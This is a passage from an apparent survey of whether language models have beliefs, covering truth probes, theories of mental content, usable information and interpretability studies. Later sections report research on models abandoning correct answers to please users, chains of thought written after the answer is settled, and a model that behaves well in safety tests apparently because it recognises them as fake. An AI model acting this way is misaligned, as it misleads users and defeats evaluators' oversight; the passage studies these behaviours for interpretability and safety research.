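Rules such as the Brier score measure the accuracy of degrees of belief. If a state gives a statement the probability $x$, the penalty is $(1-x)^2$ when the statement is true and $x^2$ when it is false. A forecaster whose degree of belief is $p$ and who reports $x$ expects a penalty of $p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2$, which is smallest at $x = p$.

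It is hard to test whether a model uses a pattern as a belief because we don't know what else the model is trying to do. If an engineer changes a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, she can expect it to continue with "is" rather than "are". Changing a belief often has no single expected effect. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help both a model that informs people and one that deceives them, but these models will write very different things.

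All four standards can be met to different degrees. People are only roughly coherent, and we still say they have beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared language models' internal states with a formal theory of probability and found little exact coherence. It uses the theory as a reference point to measure how far a model departs from coherence, so a state could still count as belief-like to some extent.

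Herrmann and Levinstein justify the standards partly by the state's role in the model and partly by its usefulness to us. They prefer accuracy to a requirement that beliefs be reasonable given the model's training data, because reasonableness is much harder to test. They also decide that a state that plays the role of belief wouldn't count if we couldn't easily measure or interpret it. So usefulness matters in their account too, even though it is about what happens inside the model.

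It matters most for uniformity, which Herrmann and Levinstein call a pragmatic requirement. Suppose a model tracks the truth about cities in one layer and about mathematics in another, and nobody knows which layer to check for a new subject. They would say that the model somehow tracks truth but has no useful representation of it. If researchers then discovered a rule that predicts the right layer, the same model would do well on uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein say the requirement stays the same and only what satisfies it changes. But the model hasn't changed either, so saying that it has a belief-like state partly describes what researchers can do.

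They also say that if no internal state meets the standards, attributing beliefs to language models probably won't be very helpful. Smolin and Wilder's results count against this. They predicted the decisions of capable models well from an inferred degree of belief, without looking at any activations. Attributing beliefs to one of those models would still be useful even if it had no uniform truth direction. The four standards are better understood as requirements for finding a belief inside a model than for having one.

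### How well do models meet them?

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, apply all four standards to language models. They train linear probes, with controls, on two kinds of activations: the vectors passed between layers and the outputs of single attention heads. Large models do well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changes their behavior. Mendozza and Søgaard find moderate coherence, which they measure by calibrating the probes and applying them to other datasets. Probes trained on varied data find truth directions that are consistent across subjects. The results are especially encouraging for single heads.

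Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their findings support attributing propositional attitudes to language models on some standard theories of belief, such as minimal functionalism, a version of the view that a state is a belief because of its causal role. This is the most direct evidence so far that one kind of internal state can do well on all four standards. But as with steering in general, a change in behaviour is weaker evidence than a change appropriate to a belief with the altered content. Moderate coherence is also harder to interpret than high accuracy, because it could mean that the models' states are somewhat inconsistent, or that the states are consistent but the probes respond partly to something other than truth.

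Uniformity across varied training data has a similar weakness. Suppose one neuron in a model is at 1 for true statements about cities, −1 for false ones, and 0 for statements about numbers. A second neuron marks truth about numbers in the same way and is at 0 for statements about cities. A probe trained on both subjects would find the single direction (1, 1), which classifies both kinds of statement correctly, although the model has two separate markers. Testing the probe on a third subject might reveal this. So might ablating the first neuron, which should affect the model's answers about cities but not about numbers.

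### Believing it or going along with it

Friedman and Duede think that a state could meet all four standards and still be mere acceptance, a notion they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A lawyer who accepts that her client is innocent lets this assumption guide what she does throughout the defence. She keeps it roughly consistent with her other assumptions, and she can make similar assumptions about any subject. If most of her assumptions are true, they also meet the standard of accuracy.

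They suggest distinguishing the two by varying the context and what is at stake. The engineer could do this with the travel assistant. She would first need a probe that reads how strongly the assistant's activations mark "The meeting starts at nine" as true. Then she would change one thing at a time:

| Change to the conversation | Reading if the assistant believes it | Reading if it only accepts it |
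|---|---|---|
| A reliable email says the meeting has moved to ten | Falls | May stay high while the plan relies on it |
| Being late would now cost the user her job | Stays the same | May fall, if relying on it becomes too risky |
| The user asks for a plan that assumes nine, without giving a reason | Stays the same | Rises |

The engineer would have to make sure that the user's request contains no hidden evidence of when the meeting starts, since people often ask for a plan based on nine because the meeting does start at nine. She would also have to recheck the probe in each version of the conversation. Poulis and colleagues found that instructions can change the truth direction itself, so a different reading might only show that the probe no longer works. Friedman and Duede think that working out the right dataset would be a research task in its own right.

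A reading that changes with the context wouldn't settle the matter either, because some philosophers think that people's beliefs are *fragmented*, meaning that different situations bring out different ones. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang, 2025) reports that models withdrew an answer only when their activations marked it as wrong as they were writing it. These markings often disagreed with what the models knew when asked simple factual questions, and steering them changed whether the models withdrew their answers. If a model treats its own answer as correct mid-conversation but rejects it when asked separately, its beliefs may be fragmented, or it may be going along with what it has already written. New evidence could help distinguish the two, since a belief should change when the user quotes an encyclopaedia that contradicts it, while mere acceptance might last as long as it is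 convenient in the conversation.

### Four theories about one direction

Even if the engineer shows that the assistant relies on a truth direction, she may have misnamed it. The direction might instead mark statements that people commonly make, most of which are true. Philosophers have proposed several theories of what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy conditions from all the leading ones. This is good evidence that models represent something, but the theories don't agree on what this direction would represent.

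On *informational* theories, a state represents what it carries information about. For Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if, under the right background conditions, the state makes it certain. Others require only that the state make it more probable. Suppose half the statements in a test are true, and the direction is active for exactly those that are commonly believed, 95% of which are true. When the direction is active, the probability that a statement is true rises from 50% to 95%. The direction therefore carries information about both truth and common belief on the weaker definition, but only about common belief on Dretske's.

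Better statistics can't always show which of two contents a model's activations represent. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave models sequences produced by processes with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a sequence would assign probabilities to the possible hidden states and use them to derive probabilities for the next symbol. The researchers tested whether activations contained the hidden-state probabilities or only the next-symbol probabilities. For one process, each set of probabilities is a linear function of the other, so any linear probe that can read one can also read the other, and its results can't show which one the activations represent.

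On *causal* theories, a state represents what normally causes it or is suitably connected to it in some other causal way. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that facts about Amsterdam can shape a language model that has never been there, because those facts cause people to write the texts that shape the model. This causal chain links the truth direction to the facts, and also to the beliefs and sentences in between. Jerry Fodor had a way of choosing between these links. Painted mules can make someone think of zebras, but only because zebras do, so the thought is about zebras. By the same reasoning, the direction would be about truth if false but popular claims activated it only because they resemble truths, and about popularity if true claims activated it only because they are popular.

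*Structural* theories explain representation by how states relate to each other. A map represents a region because distances on the paper match distances on the ground. Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence that models' internal states for colours, directions, places and dates are related in ways that match the real relations. For truth, the relations that matter are logical. If the direction marks a statement as true, it should mark its negation as false, and it should mark "A and B" as true only if it marks both parts as true. But truth in a consistent novel follows the same rules, so logical structure can't determine whether the direction represents what is true in Amsterdam or what is true in a story about it.

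According to *teleological* theories, a state's content depends on the function it was selected for. Toads have cells that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution favoured toads with such cells because those toads caught more flies. On Karen Neander's version, the cells represent small, dark, moving objects, so a toad that snaps at a passing pellet isn't misrepresenting it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can select for functions as evolution does, because it keeps weights that reduce a model's errors. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training adjusts weights in the direction that reduces error.

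This theory is most interesting when applied to truth, because the two phases of training select for different things. Learning to predict text favours weights that track what people write, including popular mistakes. Later training often rewards correct answers. If a direction arose in the first phase and the second kept it because it helped the model get facts right, a defender of the teleological theory would have to say which phase determines its function. Researchers could investigate this by comparing a model before and after the later training, a comparison they can't make with the toad's ancestors.

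### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan doubts that a theory of this kind is needed. In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), she argues that a computational explanation of a capacity consists of the mathematical function the system computes, how the system does so, and the facts about its normal surroundings that make computing it useful. Saying that one of the system's states represents an edge, for instance, adds a *gloss* to this explanation. The gloss connects the mathematics to the capacity we wanted to explain, such as seeing objects, and our explanatory purposes help determine which gloss is appropriate.

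Certain cells in a visual system might compute where brightness changes suddenly. In our world, these changes usually happen at the edges of objects, so we say the cells detect edges. If they usually happened at the borders of shadows instead, the cells could do the same computation, and we would say they detect shadows.

On Egan's view, the engineer could give a complete account of how the truth direction works without using the word "truth". She would describe which activations the direction combines, which inputs produce a large value along it and how it affects later layers. If she wanted to explain how the assistant gives reliable advice, she might add that the direction represents truth. A colleague who studies how models imitate text might say instead that it represents what people are likely to affirm, without disagreeing with her about anything in the network.

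The gloss still has to fit the facts. If the direction is inactive for a popular mistake that the model has often read, "what people are likely to affirm" is a poor description for either purpose. Egan and the defenders of the four theories disagree about cases where two descriptions fit everything the model does. The defenders think a further fact about the model's causal history or training determines which content is right, while Egan would choose between the descriptions based on the purpose of the explanation. If she is right, van Dijk and colleagues can't assign usefulness only to the everyday attribution and leave the activations to a purely mechanistic account, because scientists who label a pattern with a content also choose that description partly for its usefulness.

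### From the mechanism to a list of attitudes

Chalmers is more optimistic about getting from mechanisms to mental states. His long-term goal is *thought logging*, in which a system records another AI system's propositional attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A fuller log would also include the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

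He compares this with *radical interpretation*, the problem of working out what someone believes, wants and means without knowing any of it in advance. Donald Davidson wanted to solve it from behaviour, while David Lewis allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about the person. Nobody has all those facts about a human brain, but engineers have a neural network's weights, activations and outputs, and can find out what it would do with other inputs.

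However, Chalmers says that turning lists of numbers into a log requires a *psychosemantic* theory, which specifies the conditions under which a system has a given attitude to a given proposition. No complete theory exists, and he isn't certain that one is possible. Most existing theories rely on information (what a state correlates with), use (what it leads to), or both. He thinks information works fairly well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for those concepts but often allows more than one interpretation.

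Current methods, such as *causal tracing*, are incomplete. In causal tracing, researchers have a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" and then corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer answers "Paris". They restore the original activations one layer at a time to find which ones bring the answer back. By changing the weights at that point, they can make the model say "Rome" and also advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower. In some ways the model then acts as if its belief had changed, but Chalmers notes that it doesn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome. He also points out that the method handles only one proposition at a time, which researchers must choose beforehand, so it couldn't record a thought nobody had anticipated.

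A log also has to distinguish the attitudes, but Herrmann and Levinstein's standards cover only belief. Accuracy doesn't apply to desires, because someone who misses a train wasn't mistaken in wanting to catch it. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also found no direct counterpart to accuracy when it applied the four standards to states that resemble emotions in language models. It found the best support for use and only partial support for coherence, and it didn't consider uniformity established.

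Chalmers suggests that researchers may have to refine the familiar attitudes for AI systems or replace some of them. He allows for *generalised* propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat might count as representing that the room is at 60 degrees and having the goal of warming it to 70. This would let researchers start a log before settling whether the system has mental states, but they would still have to say what makes one state a goal and another a model of the world.

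Even for belief, content and attitude may be stored separately. In *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* (2026), Steele and colleagues study how models keep a character's beliefs apart from reality. In three models, they located the activations that hold the answer to a question about a belief, such as "blue", and swapped them into the computation for a question about reality, or the other way round. This moved the reading 87 to 95% of the way towards the swapped value. The models seem to hold both kinds of answer in the same format, while other activations that depend on the question determine which one the model reports. If so, a log based on the stored value alone could record "almond milk" in the story about Noor's pitcher, but not whether this was the fact or only Noor's belief.

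## What activation patterns add to what behaviour already shows

A model's weights and the prompt determine every activation and the probability of every reply. An engineer who knew the weights and the prompt and had unlimited computing power would therefore learn nothing from a probe, because she could calculate its reading in advance, as well as what the model would say in any other conversation.

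### Why a limited observer still learns something

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $X$ is the prompt, $A(X)$ the activations it produces in a model with known weights, and $Y$ whatever we want to predict about the model, then

$$I(A(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

because processing can't create information. But mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore define *usable information* relative to an observer:

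$$\text{usable information} = U_F(Y) - U_F(Y\mid X), \qquad U_F(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in F}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(Y\mid X)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of prediction rules $f$ the observer can use. $U_F(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$, in bits, that remains when she applies the best of these rules to $X$, and $U_F(Y)$ is her uncertainty without $X$. If she can use any rule, usable information equals mutual information.

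Decrypting a message increases its usable information. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, this doesn't violate the inequality above, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The layers of a network can do the same for an engineer, by turning words into activations from which a simple probe can read whether a statement is true. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which counts only what an observer gains beyond something she already has. If $B$ is the behaviour she has seen, the activations add

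$$U_F(Y\mid B) - U_F(Y\mid B, A)$$

This quantity depends on what she can calculate, what she has already observed and what she wants to predict, so it measures a pragmatic gain. Attributions of belief are useful for the same reason. Dennett's Martian, who predicts human affairs by physics alone, doesn't need them either.

### Ignorance or deference

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that Yangon is the capital of Myanmar, and the chatbot agrees. The capital is actually Naypyidaw. The chatbot may lack this fact, or it may have the fact and defer to the user. The engineer considers both equally likely. She has a probe that reads "false" for the user's claim in 90% of cases of deference and 30% of cases of ignorance. (All these numbers are invented.) If it reads "false" now, then by Bayes' rule

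$$P(\text{deference}\mid\text{"false"}) = \frac{0.5\cdot 0.9}{0.5\cdot 0.9 + 0.5\cdot 0.3} = 75\%$$

If it doesn't, the probability of deference falls to 12.5%. On average, the reading removes about 0.30 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty.

She could also open a new chat and ask which of four cities is the capital of Myanmar. Suppose a model that has the fact answers correctly 95% of the time, and a model that lacks it guesses correctly 25% of the time.

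| Evidence | Probability of deference |
|---|---|
| None beyond the chatbot's agreement | 50% |
| The probe reads "false" | 75% |
| Right answer in a new chat | 79% |
| Both, if their errors are independent | 92% |

In this example, one well-chosen question is slightly more informative than the probe. Using the probe as well adds some information, but a second question might add as much.

A third possibility is that the chatbot had the fact but changed its mind because the user sounded sure. A right answer in a new chat doesn't distinguish this from deference, because the user's claim isn't in that chat. The probe might distinguish them, since it reads the activations from the original conversation. A further question in that conversation might also do so if it makes agreement less important, such as where to send a letter to Myanmar's parliament.

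### Models that give in

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied real cases of this kind. They asked two small open models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, questions from the 817-question TruthfulQA dataset. After each answer, the user replied with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 21% of all cases, or about 40% of the cases where its first answer was correct.

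The best linear probe on Gemma's layers was 99.6% accurate at distinguishing conversations in which the model gave in from those in which it didn't. We can't learn much from this about what activations add, because the examples included the model's second reply. When the model gave in, that reply often began with something like "You are absolutely correct to question me!", so the probe may have detected an apology that anyone could read.

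They then used the probes' directions to steer the models away from giving in, which worked best on a small number of attention heads. The table shows how often, in percent, the models abandoned a correct answer, including on MMLU, a broader test of knowledge.

| Change to the model or prompt | Gemma, TruthfulQA | Llama, TruthfulQA | Gemma, MMLU | Llama, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 63.9 |
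| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 | 52.1 | 58.3 |
| Steering heads in a random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 | 53.8 | 61.9 |
| Steering heads in the probes' directions | 34.4 | 25.0 | 44.4 | 58.8 |

Only the result for Llama on TruthfulQA is large, and even there a random push produced a third of the reduction. The percentages for TruthfulQA all fit a test set of 164 questions. If that is its size, Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For Llama on MMLU, the written instruction worked as well as steering.

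Researchers could use the activations to change the model's behaviour, sometimes more than they could with an instruction. The activations were less useful for deciding between rival attributions, because a correct first answer is already evidence that the model has the fact. One result does bear on whether the user has persuaded the model when it gives in. When Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma in a direction associated with truthfulness, both its first and second answers became more accurate, but it abandoned correct answers as often as it did without steering. This suggests that giving in depends on something other than what the model represents as true. To show that the model still represents its first answer as true when it gives in, they would have to read a truth probe at that moment.

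### An answer before the reasoning ends

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. A reader naturally assumes that the model is still working on the question while it writes. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, with multiple-choice questions. They tried to predict the model's final answer from the beginning of its reasoning in three ways:

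- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- In *forced answering*, they cut the reasoning off and made the model answer immediately.
- A second language model, the *monitor*, read the text so far and judged whether the first model had settled on an answer.

The labels for the probe were the model's own final answers, right or wrong. This avoids the problem with truth probes, whose labels would be the same whatever the model believed. The probe also combined activations from many tokens, with learned weights for how much each token counted. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU questions, it predicted the final answer with 87.98% accuracy, averaged over all points in the reasoning. A linear probe that saw only one token at a time achieved 31.85%, only slightly better than guessing.

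Boppana and colleagues also trained the better probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24%. They take this to show that their probe reads out the answer rather than computing it, but no probe can predict random labels for new questions. A better reason to believe them is that such a simple probe is unlikely to contain enough information about history or biology to answer the questions itself.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the monitor became accurate only later. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, so the written reasoning seems to have contributed to the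 answer on those questions.

The probe clearly predicted the final answer better than the text did. It also helped decide whether the model was still working out its answer or already had one. Predicting the answer isn't quite enough to show that the model already had it, since a friend may know that someone will order the steak before she has decided. But the probe's confidence also tracked the model's second thoughts and sudden realisations, which weren't in the probe's labels. These occurred about half as often per step when the probe was highly confident throughout (0.020 against 0.045), as one would expect if the model had already settled on an answer.

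Forced answering, however, is a behavioural test, and it led to much the same conclusion as the probe. When the two disagreed early in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU, forced answering was right more often. The probe did better for GPT-OSS on MMLU and for some smaller models, perhaps because having their reasoning cut off was unfamiliar to them. The probe's main advantage is that it can run on activations the model computes anyway, without interrupting the model. By stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident, Boppana and colleagues used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the accuracy.

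### Words a model is ready to say

A probe finds only what its designers train it to find. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way of reading activations without choosing the content in advance. They call it the Jacobian lens and used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the activations there affects the last layer, and averaged this over positions in a thousand texts:

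$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Multiplying a new vector by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the vector would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, in an average context.

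Researchers asked the model to think of citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The model wrote only about the painting, but the lens showed "orange". When they asked it to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" and the model answered "Soccer". After they swapped the directions for "soccer" and "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new word into the model's five most probable answers 88% of the time.

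They also split the full activation vector for a concept into two parts. One part, a combination of a few lens directions, typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping this part worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the rest. So most of a concept's representation has little effect on what the model can report.

The most important finding for choosing between rival attributions comes from safety tests. A model may behave well in a test because it is well disposed or because it has recognised the test. In some tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" that didn't appear in the model's replies. When Gurnee and colleagues removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously. This supports the view that it had behaved well because it recognised the test, provided that removing similarly strong representations of unrelated words doesn't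 have the same effect.

More behavioural testing might not have worked as well. An evaluator can make the scenario more realistic, but a model that recognises tests may recognise the new one too. Further questions can reveal whether a chatbot knows the capital of Myanmar, because it has little reason to answer differently when tested. They are less helpful when the mental state attributed to the model implies that it behaves differently under observation.

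The lens also led to a new way of changing behaviour. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the representations the training had added largely undid the improvement. A developer could have trained the better behaviour directly, so this result is more important as evidence that the representations affect what the model does than as a training method.

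The lens has limits that matter for attribution. It mainly finds single-token concepts, and a word like "fake" doesn't specify what the model takes to be fake. A word's absence from the lens also proves little. The model correctly continued a passage in the past tense even though "past" never appeared in the lens. The word appeared only when the researchers asked about the time of the events.

### The case for starting from behaviour

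Friedman and Duede think that work of this kind looks for mental states at the wrong level. They build on *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), in which Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argue that neuroscientists should usually analyse a behaviour before they study the neurons that produce it. Someone can know how to change a system without understanding it. In one experiment, researchers applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor running three video games. They could record everything and disable any part, but they couldn't explain how the processor worked, even though its design was already known.

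Research on mirror neurons shows how this can lead to a mistaken attribution. These neurons fire both when a monkey acts and when it sees another individual do the same thing, and many researchers concluded that the monkey understands what the other is trying to do. Krakauer and colleagues object that nobody had independently tested whether the monkey understands the other's goal, so the conclusion was an interpretation, not a result.

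Friedman and Duede also take a more encouraging example from them, that of electric fish. These fish locate objects with an electric field and change it when another fish's field interferes. Researchers first studied this with signals that covered the whole body. They realised only by watching the fish hunt that whole-body signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produce local ones. When they used local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed. They had needed to observe the fish's behaviour to know what to look for inside them.

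Friedman and Duede propose to study language models in the same way, with conversation as their natural environment. Researchers would vary the model's training and standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools the model can use and how much of the conversation it retains. Friedman and Duede want *severe tests*, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. The difference between rival attributions, such as belief and acceptance, lies in how behaviour varies between situations, so researchers cannot decide between them using a reading from only one situation.

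They also argue that people may not need to look inside a model to answer the questions that matter most to them. In one study they describe, Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on issues such as banning single-use plastics, and let them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated the issue or read about it, their stated views had shifted significantly, and so had their choices. Someone who relies on a chatbot can conclude that it may change its advice during a long conversation, whether or not it has beliefs. In another study, models' false statements tended to read more like stories, so a user can be more careful with answers that read that way.

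Friedman and Duede don't reject mechanistic work, but they don't expect it to be the largest part of the explanation. They seem right to start with behaviour, because the three studies above all depend on it for their labels or their measure of success. Without behavioural evidence, nobody would have known that one direction was related to giving in to users, or that a list of words was related to what a model can report.

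Behaviour may still not be enough. By their own standard, a safety test isn't a severe test of good dispositions if a badly disposed model would recognise it and pass too. They mention this problem but leave open how to design tests that account for it. Evidence from activations can make the test more severe by exposing a badly disposed model that passes only while it represents the situation as fake.

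### What access to the inside is worth

Herrmann and Levinstein draw the opposite conclusion from the differences between models and people. We can find out what people believe by offering them bets or paying them for accurate forecasts. Models can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can see every weight and activation in a model, change any of them and observe the result. Everyday psychology has worked well without such access to people's brains, but Herrmann and Levinstein argue that for models we have much less behavioural evidence and much more internal evidence.

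The first half of this comparison now looks too pessimistic. Smolin and Wilder offered capable models bets that paid nothing, and the models' responses fitted the probabilities they stated. Models that use tools and run code also give researchers more behaviour to study than a few lines of text. Herrmann and Levinstein also count it as an advantage that a model starts every conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. But this helps behavioural researchers just as much, because they can ask the same model a thousand different questions after the same conversation, whereas a person would remember the first question when answering the second.

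The second half is right only for people who have the weights. A user of a commercial chatbot usually can't see any activations, so she can get this evidence only through the company that runs it. And as the microprocessor example shows, someone can read every number without knowing what the numbers mean.

Internal evidence is most useful when behaviour is scarce, as with unresponsive patients; when it is hard to collect, for example if one would have to interrupt a model at every step; or when the system may adapt its behaviour to the test. For an ordinary question about what a chatbot knows, asking it several times in different ways is often easier and at least as informative.

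### When a probe and behaviour disagree

Suppose the chatbot again says that Yangon is the capital of Myanmar, and the probe again reads "false". The engineer should first ask how common deference is. The earlier result of 75% assumed that it was as common as ignorance. If only 2% of such agreements are cases of deference, the same reading gives

$$\frac{0.02\cdot 0.9}{0.02\cdot 0.9 + 0.98\cdot 0.3} \approx 6\%$$

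and the chatbot most likely doesn't know the capital. A probe that is right fairly often can still be wrong most times it reports something rare.

Next, she should check the probe in conversations like this one, using claims for which she already has good evidence of what the model knows. A probe trained on isolated sentences may fail when a user insists on something. She can also measure usable information for single cases, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that it can be negative, meaning the predictor would have done better without the extra input. If the readings regularly make her predictions worse in such conversations, she should ignore the probe there.

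If the probe passes this check, she needs a situation in which the two attributions predict different behaviour. She could ask the chatbot to plan a visit to Myanmar's parliament, or tell it that the user has changed his mind about Yangon. A chatbot that only deferred should now say Naypyidaw, whereas one that lacks the fact shouldn't unless it guesses. She could also change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the plan changes. If the plan stays the same, the probe may be reading one of the many parts of the model's activations that hardly affect its output.

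Sometimes no such situation is available, or the model might recognise it as a test. She then has to act on a probability, and what she should do depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A 6% chance that a model is hiding dangerous knowledge might be reason enough to delay its release, but it would be a poor basis for telling a court that the model had lied.

The disagreement could also persist. Suppose the probe reads "false" every time, while the chatbot sends visitors to a parliament in Yangon, addresses letters to ministries there and corrects users who mention Naypyidaw. Dispositionalists would say the chatbot believes Yangon is the capital. Representationalists should probably agree, because the pattern the probe detects plays no role in the chatbot's inferences and actions. The engineer should then stop calling that pattern "false" and find out what else it responds to.
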